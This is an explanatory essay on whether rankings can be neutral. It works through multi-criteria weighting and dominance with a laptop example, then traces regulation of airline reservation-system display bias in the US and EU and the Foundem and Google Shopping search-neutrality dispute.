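# Search and recommendation neutrality, and what ranking options implies

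## What it would mean for a ranking to be neutral

A ranking is an ordered list of options, such as the pages a search engine returns, the hotels on a booking site, the posts in a social media feed or the products an AI assistant suggests. People tend to choose options near the top, so whoever makes the list has some power over what they read, buy and do. Since the 1980s, competitors, regulators and campaigners have asked for neutral rankings. They usually mean that the ranker (the company, office or program that produces the list) should not favour anyone, least of all itself. Critics reply that no order can be neutral, because every order expresses somebody's values.

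The two sides are often talking about different things. It helps to take a ranking apart before deciding who is right.

### Where a ranker makes choices

A website that ranks laptops must first decide which ones to consider. It could include only those it sells, those sold by any shop in the country, or second-hand machines as well. A laptop left out cannot appear in the ranking, and the buyer will probably never know it was missing.

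Next the site filters the options. The buyer may set a hard requirement, a condition that an option must meet, such as a price under 1,000 euros. The site may add its own filters, such as dropping sellers who deliver late. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual on comparing options on several criteria, explains that an option below a minimum level is excluded however well it does on the other criteria. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a newer guide for the same civil service, also allows minimums but tells analysts not to set them more tightly than they need to.

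The site then needs criteria, the features by which it compares the remaining options. Price and battery life are easier to measure than the feel of a keyboard, which is one reason sites sort by price. *Multi-criteria analysis* puts the typical number of criteria for a decision between six and twenty, and at a hundred or more for something like siting a nuclear waste facility.

A ranker with several criteria usually combines them in a weighted sum, V = w1v1 + w2v2 + …, where each v is an option's score on one criterion, often from 0 to 100, and each w is a weight that sets how much that criterion counts relative to the others. Although the scores can be based on measurement, the weights cannot, and the Government Analysis Function instructs analysts to get them from the people making the decision.

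Last, the site has to break ties. Alphabetical order favours makers whose names begin with A. A random draw among laptops gives more first places to a maker with twenty models than a random draw among makers would.

Few rankers go through these steps one by one. When a program infers its weights from millions of past clicks, nobody sets them directly. But its developers still chose the pool and the filters, and decided to treat clicks as a guide to what people want.

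### Three laptops

Take three machines and two criteria.

| Laptop | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 euros | 8 hours |
| B | 900 euros | 11 hours |
| C | 1,500 euros | 11 hours |

B costs less than C and its battery lasts as long. Decision theorists say that B dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any buyer who cares only about price and battery life can accept ranking B above C, regardless of their wealth or how much battery life matters to them. *Skyline Operators and Regret Minimization Techniques for Managing User Preferences* (2022) points out that this kind of comparison requires users to state only which direction is better on each feature, not how much one feature matters relative to another.

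C is dominated only if the buyer cares about nothing except price and battery. If C has a much better screen and the buyer cares about screens, it is no longer dominated. The Government Analysis Function gives a worked example in which two of six options for a crisis response centre are dominated, but it warns that removing them would be premature because cost was not among the criteria. An option that is worse on everything else can still be the sensible one to buy if it is cheap enough.

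The figures do not determine whether A or B is better. B costs 300 euros more and runs three hours longer, so the buyer pays 100 euros for each extra hour. Whether that is a good deal depends on the buyer's trade-off rate, which is how much of one criterion a person would give up for one more unit of another. A student who always sits near a socket may want A, and a surveyor who spends the day in a field may want B, even if they agree on every figure in the table. The same is true of A and C, so the figures determine the order of only one of the three pairs. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

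The difficulty of comparing A and B does not make them tied. *Multi-criteria analysis* distinguishes between options that are hard to compare and options between which people are indifferent. If A and B were exactly equal, taking ten euros off A would make it the better choice. But at 590 euros with eight hours of battery, A is still cheaper than B and still runs out sooner, so it remains unclear from the table which is better. A site that applies its tie-breaking rule to A and B therefore treats them as equal when nobody has shown that they are.

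Dominance could put little of a real list in order. Suppose 1,000 laptops, whose price and battery life are unrelated, are lined up from cheapest to most expensive. The laptop in place k is undominated only if its battery outlasts those of all the cheaper ones, and the chance of that is 1 in k. Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/1,000 gives about 7 undominated laptops, few enough for a buyer to read through. But the number rises quickly with more criteria. The general formula in Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, gives about 157 undominated laptops out of 1,000 for five criteria and about 765 for ten.

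With twenty criteria, dominance almost disappears. The chance that one laptop beats another on all twenty is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, and 1,000 laptops make about a million ordered pairs, so we should expect about one case of dominance in the whole catalogue. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that this change happens when the number of criteria reaches about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 20 for 1,000 options.

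These figures assume that the criteria are independent, but in shops they rarely are. Better batteries, for example, cost more. When criteria conflict like this, dominance is even rarer. In a second model that Hwang and colleagues describe, two conflicting criteria leave about 56 of 1,000 options undominated, compared with 7 when the criteria are independent. Criteria that rise and fall together make dominance more common. The remark in *Multi-criteria analysis* that "in practice, dominance is rare" is therefore what we would expect from the mathematics.

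The buyer can settle part of the ranking without giving exact weights. If the buyer requires at least ten hours of battery, A is eliminated and B ranks above C. If the buyer says instead that an extra hour is worth more than 100 euros, B ranks above A. *Multi-objective optimization* (2022) describes a method in which fewer options stay undominated as the user's statements constrain the weights more tightly.

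### Three claims in one slogan

"Every ranking encodes values" can mean that the order changes what people choose, that choosing an order requires weights the facts do not determine, or that the order serves the ranker's interests. People shift between these meanings, but each can be true while the other two are false.

The order of options can influence what people choose. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) uses the example of a grocery that puts the healthy cereals at eye level. Every cereal is still available, but customers are more likely to pick up the healthy ones. Experiments on websites and ballots have measured the same position effect, the change in views or choices due only to an option's place in the list. If a charity with nothing to sell lists B above C, some hurried readers will buy B just because it came first. The order influences them even though the charity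 has no stake in the outcome and needed no weights to rank the two, because B dominates C.

Suppose the same charity puts A above B for a single reader, who studies both entries and would pick the same machine whatever the order. The order influences nobody and nobody profits from it, but the charity could not have produced it from the prices and battery lives alone. It must also have used a rate for trading price against battery life, either its own or one it attributed to the reader. Phillips-Brown uses this version of the slogan to argue that neutral search is impossible.

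A ranking can also reflect the shop's interests. For example, a shop might put C above B because C's maker pays a flat fee for the top place, which the shop keeps even if every visitor ignores the order. The shop isn't making up for missing facts, since anyone who cares only about price and battery would put B first.

The distinction matters most when someone accuses a ranker of cheating. Suppose the shop defends its listing of C by saying that all rankings involve judgement. That is true of A and B, but it doesn't justify the listing of C, because the complaint was about the shop's interests and the reply is about weights. A shop could also put B above A because it earns more on B. Phillips-Brown would say that the shop's financial interest then supplements the aim of the ranking, by deciding something the aim left open, whereas with C it overrides the aim. Rankers can avoid letting their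 interests override the aim, but it is much less clear whether they can avoid letting them supplement it.

### Neutral towards whom

Anyone demanding neutrality must also specify what the ranker should be neutral towards. Market regulators mostly care about neutrality towards providers. They want the ranker not to favour one airline, seller or website over another and, above all, not to place its own services above comparable ones, a practice called self-preferencing. Arguments about news and elections concern neutrality towards viewpoints. A third kind, familiar from political philosophy, is neutrality towards people's ideas of a good life.

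A ranker can satisfy one of these and fail another. A jobs site that sorts vacancies by salary treats all employers alike, but its order suits people who care most about pay better than people who want free evenings. A news page that gives each publisher one slot treats publishers equally, but if nine in ten publishers hold the same view of a referendum, the page gives that view more space.

A ranking's neutrality can also be judged by what the ranker intends or by what the ranking brings about. The political philosopher Patten draws this distinction for governments in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). A state breaks neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good life more or less successful. It breaks neutrality of effect when its policy can be expected to help some conceptions more than others, relative to a suitable baseline. Patten thinks neutrality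 of aim is too weak a test. Legislators might give the majority religion official status because they expect this to make citizens respect the state more, without any view on whether the religion is true. They would not be aiming to promote the faith, but most people would still call an established church a clear departure from neutrality. Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which depends on whether the policy itself helps or hinders rival conceptions equally.

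Few people defend neutrality of effect, even among those who want a neutral state. They generally mention it only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. It looks even harder for rankings, because a list has only one first place and whatever occupies it gains. Rotating positions could even out the effects over many lists, but not within one list that people use.

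Neutrality of aim is achievable, and companies usually claim it, but it is unclear how much it protects anyone. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine whose operator has no political purpose but gives heavy weight to salience, roughly how much people already discuss a subject. The P Party, a small party that already struggles for attention, sinks in the results and gets even less. It can complain that the operator could just as well have given salience less weight. The Q Party also suffers, but it has no such complaint, because its pages are less relevant than its rivals' however the factors that make up relevance are weighted. The Q Party is like laptop C ranked below B, while the P Party is more like laptop A ranked below B. Salience here is a facially neutral criterion, a sorting rule that names no provider but may still systematically favour some of them.

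None of this settles whether a neutral ranking would be good. Phillips-Brown distinguishes neutrality from fairness with the example of a market shared by forty search engines, each with less than 3 per cent, where some openly rank their own products first. Those that do are not neutral, but they may well be fair, since anyone who dislikes the practice can use another search engine.

### Ranking by what the user has said

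If no single order suits everyone, one remedy is to let each user supply the values. The ranker would then use only the requirements and preferences that the user has stated. It is unclear whether anyone ranking products, treatments or courses of action can do this.

Suppose a buyer types "laptop, long battery life, not too expensive". The query includes both criteria as soft preferences, which are features the buyer wants but might trade against others. It doesn't include how much of one the buyer would give up for the other. The ranker can use these words to put B above C, but not to order the options any further.

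A ranking system could ask the buyer for weights, though people find these hard to give. *Trying to bridge the gap between skyline and top-k queries* (2022) assumes that users cannot state them precisely, and adds that weights inferred from data are only estimates. Small changes in the weights may also produce large changes in the list, as *Skyline Operators and Regret Minimization Techniques for Managing User Preferences* warns.

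The ranker could also show both A and B without choosing between them. Consumer magazines do something similar when they print a table of products without an overall score. *Multi-criteria analysis* supports this approach because such a magazine has thousands of readers with different priorities. But someone still has to choose the columns, and the manual warns that readers who scan a table tend to add up across it as though every column counted equally. Three columns about the screen and one about the battery will therefore make the screen seem more important than the battery. The rows also need an order, and a voice assistant that reads out its suggestions must name one laptop first.

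The answer may therefore differ from step to step. A buyer can specify every filter and still have no say in which laptops were considered. A patient may know exactly which side effects to avoid but not how many months of life they would give up to avoid them. A ranker that has to name a single option needs much more information from its user than one that can return five.

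## Airline reservation screens and the rules against biased display, 1984 to 2004

In the 1980s and 1990s most Americans booked flights through travel agents, who used computer reservation systems, programs that listed the schedules, fares and free seats of many airlines. Airlines owned these systems. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), a study drawn from Continental Airlines' antitrust suit against American and United, reports that an industry committee was discussing a shared system for agents in the mid-1970s, but United and American, the two largest domestic airlines, pulled out and each announced its own. By the mid-1980s their systems, United's Apollo and American's Sabre, handled 70 per cent of the domestic revenue that agents booked, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Most other airlines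 relied on agents for their sales, so they had to pay for a place in systems that their competitors ran.

### What the first line was worth

A screen held about seven lines, and an agent had to call up another screen to see more flights. The US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) reports that agents were most likely to book the first flight listed. That flight was often the best one for the customer, but it also gained bookings from being first. Before 1984 every airline-owned system favoured its owner. Passengers did not usually see the screen, and most agencies relied on a single system, so it was hard for anyone to notice which flights had been moved down the list.

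The owners' gains are difficult to estimate. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that equipping an agent with Apollo instead of a rival airline's system would add 13 per cent to United's revenue. According to GAO, United later objected that this figure combined the extra tickets that an Apollo agent sold with the sales United would have lost if the agent had installed a competitor's system. Counting only the extra tickets cut the figure roughly in half.

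Neither number isolates the position effect. Agents with Apollo also had better information about United's last free seats and could issue its boarding passes. Some may have preferred the airline that supplied their equipment, a habit known as the halo effect. The Department of Transportation's *Study of Airline Computer Reservation Systems* (1988) uses the term more broadly, for all the extra passenger revenue an owner gets from its subscribing agents. GAO thought the evidence too weak to support any estimate of the gain. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers would have had to list flights in random order, as later experimenters did with hotels.

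### The 1984 rule and the ways round it

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the business side of American aviation, barred reservation systems from using an airline's identity to select or order flights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still carried a later wording of the rule years after it had lapsed. That wording bans the use of "any factors directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity" but allows any other service criteria, provided the system applies them consistently to all carriers and markets. The Board did not prescribe which criteria to use or how much each should count.

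The rule addressed the crudest case, in which a system listed its owner's flight above a better one from another airline. It did not settle whether a cheap, slow flight should rank above an expensive, fast one.

Several owners soon found ways round the rule. It applied only to a system's main display, so some offered agents a second display that was still biased. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, persuaded them to stop and in 1992 banned the practice. Other systems arbitrarily limited how many airports a non-owner airline could add to the list of connect points. A system pairs flights into connecting journeys only at the airports on this list, so connections through a missing airport were never ranked.

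The rule also let owners choose criteria that were neutral on their face but suited their own networks. The large owners ran hub-and-spoke operations, which carry passengers into a central airport and out again on another flight of the same airline. Many smaller airlines flew point to point or depended on passengers who changed to or from another carrier. A criterion that favoured connections through a hub therefore favoured the large owners without naming them. It did so less precisely than the old bias, because it also helped any non-owner with a similar network, and officials accepted that it would not necessarily harm consumers.

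### Staying with one airline

One ranking criterion was a preference for on-line connections, in which both flights belong to the same airline, over interline connections, in which the passenger changes airline. Travellers usually prefer to stay with one airline. But an airline normally times its own flights to shorten the wait between them, so a display sorted by total travel time already puts most on-line connections first. The preference therefore changes the order mainly when the on-line connection is slower.

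In an example Reno Air gave the Department of Transportation, Apollo listed seventeen on-line connections from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m. above one that combined an American flight with a Reno Air flight. The combination arrived before all seventeen, and more than four hours before nine of them. At about seven lines to a screen, an agent would have had to go to at least the third screen to see it.

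Apollo applied the same rule to every airline, but who benefited depended on what counted as a single airline. At Denver, Frontier flew jets in competition with a commuter airline that flew turboprops under United's flight code. Because of the shared code, Apollo treated a change between the commuter airline and United as an on-line connection, but a change between Frontier and United as an interline one. Frontier complained that its connections appeared so far down the screen that many agents never learned of them.

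### Apollo and the requested departure time

A second complaint concerned single-plane flights, which may stop on the way but do not require passengers to change aircraft. Galileo, the company through which United, US Airways and several other airlines ran Apollo, had changed how Apollo listed these flights. The system now relied heavily on displacement time, the gap between the departure time a traveller asked for and the time a flight left.

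Suppose a traveller asks to leave at 9:00 and the system finds three journeys. The figures are invented, and all the airports share a time zone.

| Journey | Departs | Arrives | Travel time | Gap from 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection through hub X | 9:05 | 14:50 | 5 h 45 min | 5 min |
| Connection through hub Y | 8:40 | 14:10 | 5 h 30 min | 20 min |
| One-stop flight, same plane | 10:00 | 14:00 | 4 h | 60 min |

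The one-stop flight ranks last by displacement time but first by travel time, and it reaches the destination before either connection despite leaving after both. A hub airline can offer many connections a day, so one will usually leave close to the time the traveller requests. An airline with two one-stop flights a day on the same route will rarely have one that close.

The American Society of Travel Agents, the largest association in the trade, protested that agents should not have to search five screens for a one-stop flight that was faster than the connections listed above it. For travel between Orange County, California, and Seattle, Apollo ranked America West's connection through Phoenix, well out of the way, above single-plane flights on other airlines. Alaska Airlines estimated that the new displays could cost it $15 million a year in revenue, and Midwest Express estimated its own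 loss at several million. The Department of Transportation cited both estimates with the proviso "if accurate".

Galileo answered that listing every single-plane flight first would force agents to scroll past flights that left at the wrong time before reaching any connections. Officials replied that Galileo had no evidence that agents had complained about such lists, and that few routes had many single-plane flights. In an August 1994 order, they questioned whether Galileo's displays were fair, but Galileo kept them.

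United also argued, more convincingly, that departure time matters a great deal to travellers. The traveller in the table asked for 9:00 and did not mention the length of the journey, so ranking by the stated criterion alone would produce Apollo's order. The regulator replied that most travellers care more about elapsed time, the time from departure to arrival, and that staying on one plane spares them missed connections and reduces the risk of lost luggage. That is very plausible, but it is a judgement about what travellers want but do not think to say, and about how much weight to give it.

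### Three proposals and two rules

In August 1996 the Department of Transportation proposed three rules:

- Every system would have to offer at least one display that gave on-line connections no preference over interline ones.
- Every display would have to use criteria rationally related to consumer preferences.
- Every display would have to use elapsed time as a significant factor in selecting flights from the database, or else rank single-plane flights above connections.

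In late 1997 the U.S. Department of Transportation adopted the rules on on-line connections and elapsed time, which took effect in February 1998. It deferred the rule on consumer preferences to a general review.

The deferred rule came closest to defining the purpose of a ranking. Sabre, American, Galileo, United, Delta and even Midwest Express, one of the airlines it was supposed to protect, all called it too vague. Officials had intended to enforce it only when a display seemed designed to help the system's owners and was likely to mislead a significant number of consumers by listing clearly inferior services first. They doubted they would pursue a system whose criteria matched the preferences of a substantial portion of travellers. They expected Apollo to fail this test, but United could have argued that a substantial portion of travellers care about leaving on time, and the dispute would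 then have been about how many travellers make a substantial portion.

The hesitation went back to the review of 1991 and 1992, when the Orient Airlines Association asked the Department of Transportation to require every system to show that its ranking met consumer demand. The department refused, partly because it would have had to second-guess each system's choices. It also declined to prescribe ranking criteria, partly because it doubted that there was "a single best way" to display airline services. In 1996 it added that agents would disagree about which factors to emphasise because their customers wanted different things. The department could therefore identify rankings it thought unreasonable, such as Apollo's, even though it could not say which ranking was correct.

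The rule on on-line connections fits this view because it adds a display and leaves the others alone. But it is in tension with the regulator's own evidence. When Apollo's distributor argued that agents could call up a different display with a few keystrokes, officials replied that agents were too pressed for time to do so. Yet they required only that the new display be at least as easy to use as any other, not that agents see it first, so an agent in a hurry could keep using the old one.

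### The quarrel over elapsed time

Airlines' views on ranking flights by elapsed time tended to depend on how their own schedules fared under it. During the review of 1991 and 1992, American asked that other systems make less use of elapsed time in ranking. The Department of Transportation noted an explanation in American's internal documents, which was that ranking by elapsed time tended to push American's flights down the list. In 1997 American and Sabre opposed the elapsed-time rule, arguing that "significant factor" was too vague, while Reno Air and Frontier, which gained when fast interline connections ranked higher, wanted elapsed time to count for more.

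Neither American's motive nor Reno Air's shows which airline was right. Elapsed time does have faults as a ranking criterion. When systems used it to rank non-stop flights, airlines submitted unrealistically short schedules to rank higher, and the systems' operators agreed to stop using it for those flights.

The main alternative, ranking single-plane flights above connections, was also unreliable. Alaska and Midwest Express asked for a rule that would always rank flights this way. United responded by citing an Alaska flight from San Diego to Portland that flew past Portland to Seattle and then back. The regulator rejected that rule and let each system choose between this criterion and elapsed time. It also refused to specify how much weight elapsed time had to carry, because it did not want to regulate ranking in detail.

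### Would competition have cured the bias?

The owners mainly argued that no rule was necessary because systems competed for travel agencies, and an agency would not put up with a bad display. The Department of Transportation answered that Apollo had kept its display for three years despite protests from the agents' association. Systems did offer several displays because agents wanted a choice, but the opponents could name no other case in which agents' wishes had changed a display. Officials also noticed that opposition was stronger from the airlines that owned the systems than from the systems themselves.

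Sabre's record supports the regulator here. In 1992 officials did not restrict the on-line preference, partly because every system then offered a display without it and Sabre did not use it. By 1996 every Sabre display of North American flights used it. Sabre said that it would offer a display without the preference if agencies demanded one, and estimated that creating it would cost $120,000, much less than the losses that Alaska alleged from Apollo.

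Delta and TWA objected that only Apollo had caused the trouble over single-plane flights, so the government should act against Galileo instead of imposing a rule on every system. Officials replied that other systems might copy Apollo and that the government did not have to wait for that to happen. American and United pointed to the internet as a way around the systems. That was premature in 1997, because few people booked online and some of the new booking sites themselves relied on a reservation system.

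### The end of the American rules

Within seven years the argument from the internet had become much stronger, because airlines were selling more and more tickets on their own websites. More importantly, every US airline that had controlled a reservation system had sold its stake, which removed the main reason for the rules. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules expire on 31 January 2004 and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July.

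A reservation system that no airline owns can still sell the top line of its display to the highest bidder. Officials named this "sale of bias" as the one way the systems might still distort competition between airlines. They kept the ban on biased displays for six months because they expected some systems to bias their displays if it ended immediately. After that, they would rely on their general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

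A narrower rule followed in 2016. The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) describes it as a prohibition on undisclosed bias, and it covers consumer websites as well as agents' systems. Under the text in eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), still current in July 2026, a site may favour particular airlines if a notice at the top of each results page states that the flights are not in neutral order. The site must also list the flights that best satisfy the user's selected criteria, such as lowest fare or shortest journey, above the rest. This comes close to requiring a ranking by stated criteria, but the rule does not specify which flight best satisfies a user who selects both low fare and short journey, and it allows any default settings that are not deceptive.

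### Europe's prescribed order

Like the American rule, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2299/89* (1989) banned criteria based on carrier identity. It went further by prescribing in an annex the order that the main display had to follow unless a consumer asked for a different one. Its successor, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009), is still in force in 2026 and requires agents to use a neutral display with their customers unless a customer's stated preference calls for another.

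The annex to *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* lets the agent list journeys either by fare or with non-stop flights first, sorted by departure time, followed by all other journeys, sorted by elapsed time. None of the three journeys in the table above is non-stop, so the second option sorts them by elapsed time and puts the one-stop flight first. Airlines also gain nothing under this option by understating the length of a non-stop flight, because non-stop flights are sorted by departure time.

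Neither order weighs one criterion against another, so neither requires a trade-off rate. This makes them simple, but each ignores something most travellers care about. The second lists every non-stop flight above every connection, even if the connection costs a fraction as much. When the agent switches to sorting by fare, a flight that is one euro cheaper ranks higher, however many more hours the traveller must spend in an airport.

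In May 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on multimodal booking* (2026) proposed a replacement. It drops the special rules for airlines that own reservation systems, because airlines have now sold all of those systems. It keeps the neutral display requirement and extends it to consumer booking sites for air, rail, road and water travel, except those run by small and medium-sized firms. By default, a site could rank journeys only by one or more of these criteria: final price, travel time, greenhouse gas or CO2 equivalent emissions, departure time (combined with total travel time for journeys with stops) and accessibility for disabled passengers. It could use any other criterion, including payment from a carrier, only if the user asked for it.

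The site would still choose its default from the list. Defaulting to travel time would tend to favour airlines on long routes, and defaulting to emissions would tend to favour railways, although neither would rank by carrier identity. The European Commission itself prefers cleaner journeys and hopes that showing emissions will encourage travellers to choose them. A site ranking by emissions would have to put journeys without emissions data at the bottom, however clean they were.

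## Foundem, Google and the demand for search neutrality

In the 2000s websites began to make the same complaint as the airlines, this time about Google, whose search engine had become the main way people found things on the internet. One of the first to complain was Foundem, a small British company that compared different shops' prices for the same product. Adam and Shivaun Raff, a married couple, launched it in June 2006. That month its pages dropped from the top three of Google's results into the 70s. With ten results to a page, a shopper would have had to click through seven pages to reach them.

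The Raffs came to believe that Google had demoted a competitor, and Pastor gives the same account in *Google Saw This Couple's Website as Competition and Buried It*. A more ordinary explanation, which does not entirely clear Google, is that its ranking marked the site down for copied text. The Hindu described the ranking as a combination of more than 200 signals, including how many other sites link to a page, how much of its text is unique and whether the spelling is correct. Marking down copied text makes sense because spammers fill worthless sites with it. But a price-comparison site has to repeat the shops' product names and descriptions, so it will look unoriginal however useful it is. A rule against copied text is therefore a facially neutral criterion, much like the reservation systems' preference for connections through a hub.

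Google also ran a price-comparison service that repeated the same sort of product data, but it exempted that service from the filters it applied to other sites. In 2008 it began showing the service's results in a box with pictures, at or near the top of the page. So whatever caused Foundem's fall, Google ranked Foundem by signals that it did not apply to its own service.

### Raff's definition

In December 2009 Adam Raff took the dispute to the *New York Times*. American regulators had just proposed network neutrality rules to stop internet providers from discriminating against particular services or charging them extra. In *Search, but You May Not Find*, Raff (2009) argued that search engines had become gatekeepers too and needed a similar principle. He said their only editorial policy should be that results are "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance".

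The comparison with networks is weaker than it looks, because an internet provider can carry every site's data on the same terms, while a search engine can put only one result first on a page. *Principles of Search Neutrality*, a law blog post that defended Raff's article on the day the article appeared in print, accepts that rules for search would have to be more complex than rules for networks. It still argues for such rules, on the grounds that a bottleneck can cause trouble at any layer of the internet, whether it is a cable or a list of results.

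Raff's three conditions apply to different steps of a ranking. "Comprehensive" applies to the pool of candidates, "impartial" to the treatment of providers, and "relevance" is supposed to supply the criteria and their weights. The computer scientist Lewis (2009) writes in *Search Engine Neutrality?* that Raff objected both to Google favouring its own maps over competing ones and to its down-ranking of Foundem. The complaint about Foundem may also be that Google favoured itself, or it may only be that Google misjudged the site, as any system that has to judge millions of sites will misjudge some.

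### Eight things neutrality could mean

James Grimmelmann, then a law professor in New York, wrote the best-known attack on the idea, *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011). He found eight possible meanings of the term in the academic and popular literature and concluded that none of them works.

Equality would require a search engine to treat all websites alike. Grimmelmann calls this meaning incoherent, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. Objectivity would require the engine to return only the good or correct results. He thinks this is among the worst proposals, because somebody would have to decide for users what they may see. It also assumes that a query has a correct answer, when people who type "laptop" may want to buy one, repair one or learn how they work.

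A relevance standard would require the search engine to satisfy its users as well as it can. The practical objection is that regulators could not enforce so vague a standard. Google would reply that it already tries to satisfy users, and an official who wanted to prove otherwise would need a better measure of satisfaction than Google has. This is a problem for Raff, whose definition depends on relevance. Phillips-Brown makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that relevance does not settle the order of results, even for a search engine that ranks by nothing else.

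Neutrality could also mean an absence of bias, so that the search engine does not distort the information landscape. Applying this definition requires knowing what an undistorted landscape looks like. Links on the web already favour large, long-established sites. A search engine that counts links reproduces that advantage, and designers who correct for it must decide how far to go.

Foundem's case best fits the traffic meaning of search neutrality, which holds that a search engine should not cut off sites that depend on it for visitors. But top places are scarce, and any visitors a rule guarantees to one site must come from others. Grimmelmann expects that low-quality sites would invoke search neutrality whenever they lost their places to sites that users like more.

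Two of the meanings of search neutrality concern procedure. Transparency would require search engines to publish their algorithms, and a rule against manipulation would let them rank sites only by general rules, without moving individual sites up or down. The main objection to both is spam. Spammers could use a published algorithm to learn what to fake. If a search engine could act only through general rules, a spammer who got around one would be safe until engineers wrote another.

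The remaining demand is that a search engine should not rank results for its own benefit. Google may gain by showing its own map to someone who types in an address, but the map is probably what that person wanted, so the gain alone proves little. Grimmelmann lists antitrust and stealth marketing, which is advertising passed off as something else, among the legitimate issues search engines raise, but he thinks established law deals with them better than a new principle of neutrality would.

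### Which meanings survive

Google's critics had answers to some of this. In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), the law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale had argued that competition does little to discipline a search engine, because users cannot see what it has left out or pushed down. Air passengers who never saw the travel agent's screen had the same problem. To meet the spam objection, Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", under which a small group of trusted examiners would inspect the algorithm in confidence. A reader commenting on Grimmelmann's announcement of his essay suggested publishing each algorithm once it was too old to help spammers, and letting a growing group of auditors see it sooner.

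These proposals preserve some transparency, but an examiner still has to know what to look for. Finding the signal that penalises copied text, for example, may explain why Foundem fell in the rankings without showing whether it deserved to.

Defining search neutrality as the absence of self-interest gives an examiner something definite to check. If Google applies the signal to Foundem but not to its own shopping service, the examiner can object without judging how good Foundem was. A narrow rule against manipulation is defensible for a similar reason. A search engine should be free to demote a single site for spamming, but not for competing with it. Equality and objectivity fail for the reasons Grimmelmann gives. Relevance is a sensible aim for a search engine but a poor legal test. Bias and traffic describe real losses, but an examiner can't use either to decide which site should have ranked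 higher.

If that is right, Raff and Grimmelmann disagreed less than their essays suggest. Grimmelmann wanted to leave the abuse of market power to competition law, and Foundem had complained to the European Commission under that law in November 2009, a month before Raff's article.

### Conduit, editor or adviser

In the United States, a prior question is whether the law may interfere with a ranking at all, because the First Amendment protects speech from the government. The answer depends partly on what a search engine is, and Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* (2014) compares three views of this.

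On one view, a search engine is a conduit that carries websites' speech to readers as a telephone line carries a call, and the government may require it to serve everyone on equal terms. On another, it is an editor that chooses and arranges material as a newspaper does on its front page, and the government may not dictate the arrangement. Grimmelmann prefers to think of it as an adviser that helps users find what they are looking for. He had already called a good search engine "more exquisitely sensitive to a user's interests than any other communications technology" in 2011.

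On the adviser view, a search engine gives opinions, so a court should not tell it that its ranking is wrong. But it also owes its users loyalty. If Google thought Foundem would serve a user best and still ranked it in the 70s, Google would be deceiving that user about its own opinion. A court could enforce this duty of loyalty without deciding how websites should be ranked.

Raff's comparison with network neutrality implies that search engines are conduits, but American courts have mostly treated them as editors. Search King, an Oklahoma company, sold advertising on other people's websites at prices that depended on their PageRank, the score Google computes from the links pointing to a page. In 2002 Google cut Search King's own score, and Search King sued, alleging that the cut was deliberate. In 2003 a federal court assumed that it was and still dismissed the case, holding that a PageRank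 is an opinion about a site's significance and that nobody can prove it false.

This reasoning doesn't show that Google sincerely held the opinion it published, even if the facts don't determine how significant a website is. An adviser's client would want to know whether the adviser's opinion was sincere. Google could well have won on that question too, because a trade in links priced by PageRank corrupts what PageRank measures.

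In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York residents who wrote in support of democracy in China sued Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, for excluding their work from results shown in the United States. The judge compared Baidu with a newspaper and dismissed the suit, noting that dissatisfied users could easily turn to another search engine. The writers' accusation that Baidu had made a political choice helped Baidu, because the First Amendment protects political choices most strongly.

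In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed under its own content standards. It did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior.

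Because of that reservation, anyone who tries to rank by the user's criteria alone might have a weaker claim to free speech than someone who openly imposes their own values. The reservation also makes it harder for a company to tell regulators that its results merely reflect what users want and then tell judges that those results are its own speech.

None of these cases concerned a dominant company that favoured its own products over competitors'. Being an editor also does not exempt anyone from competition law, which American newspapers have to obey like other businesses.

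### The Google Shopping case

The European Commission treated the question as one of competition, and in June 2017 it fined Google 2.42 billion euros for abusing its dominance in search. According to Reuters' *Google Is Appealing the Record 2.4 Billion Euro Fine From the EU* (2017), the Commission found that Google had given its own comparison shopping service prominent placement while demoting those of rivals. Foundem had closed in 2016.

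The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. It also had evidence that moving the first result down to third place cut its clicks by about half, so relevance alone could not explain the result's popularity. The Commission objected to Google demoting rivals with algorithms that it did not apply to its own service, while also placing that service in a box at the top of the page. It did not object to the algorithms for ordinary results or to such boxes on their own.

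Google appealed, and the EU's General Court upheld the fine in November 2021. The Verge Today's *Google eu antitrust shopping comparison loses appeal* (2021) notes that self-preferencing does not in itself breach EU competition law, but its harmful effects can. The Commission therefore had to show that Google's conduct could damage competition.

Google's main defence was that it had only tried to show users better results. The court answered that a rival's results could not get the same position or display as Google's own, even if they were more relevant. Google was therefore favouring its own service rather than better results. The court could reach that conclusion without deciding which shopping site was best.

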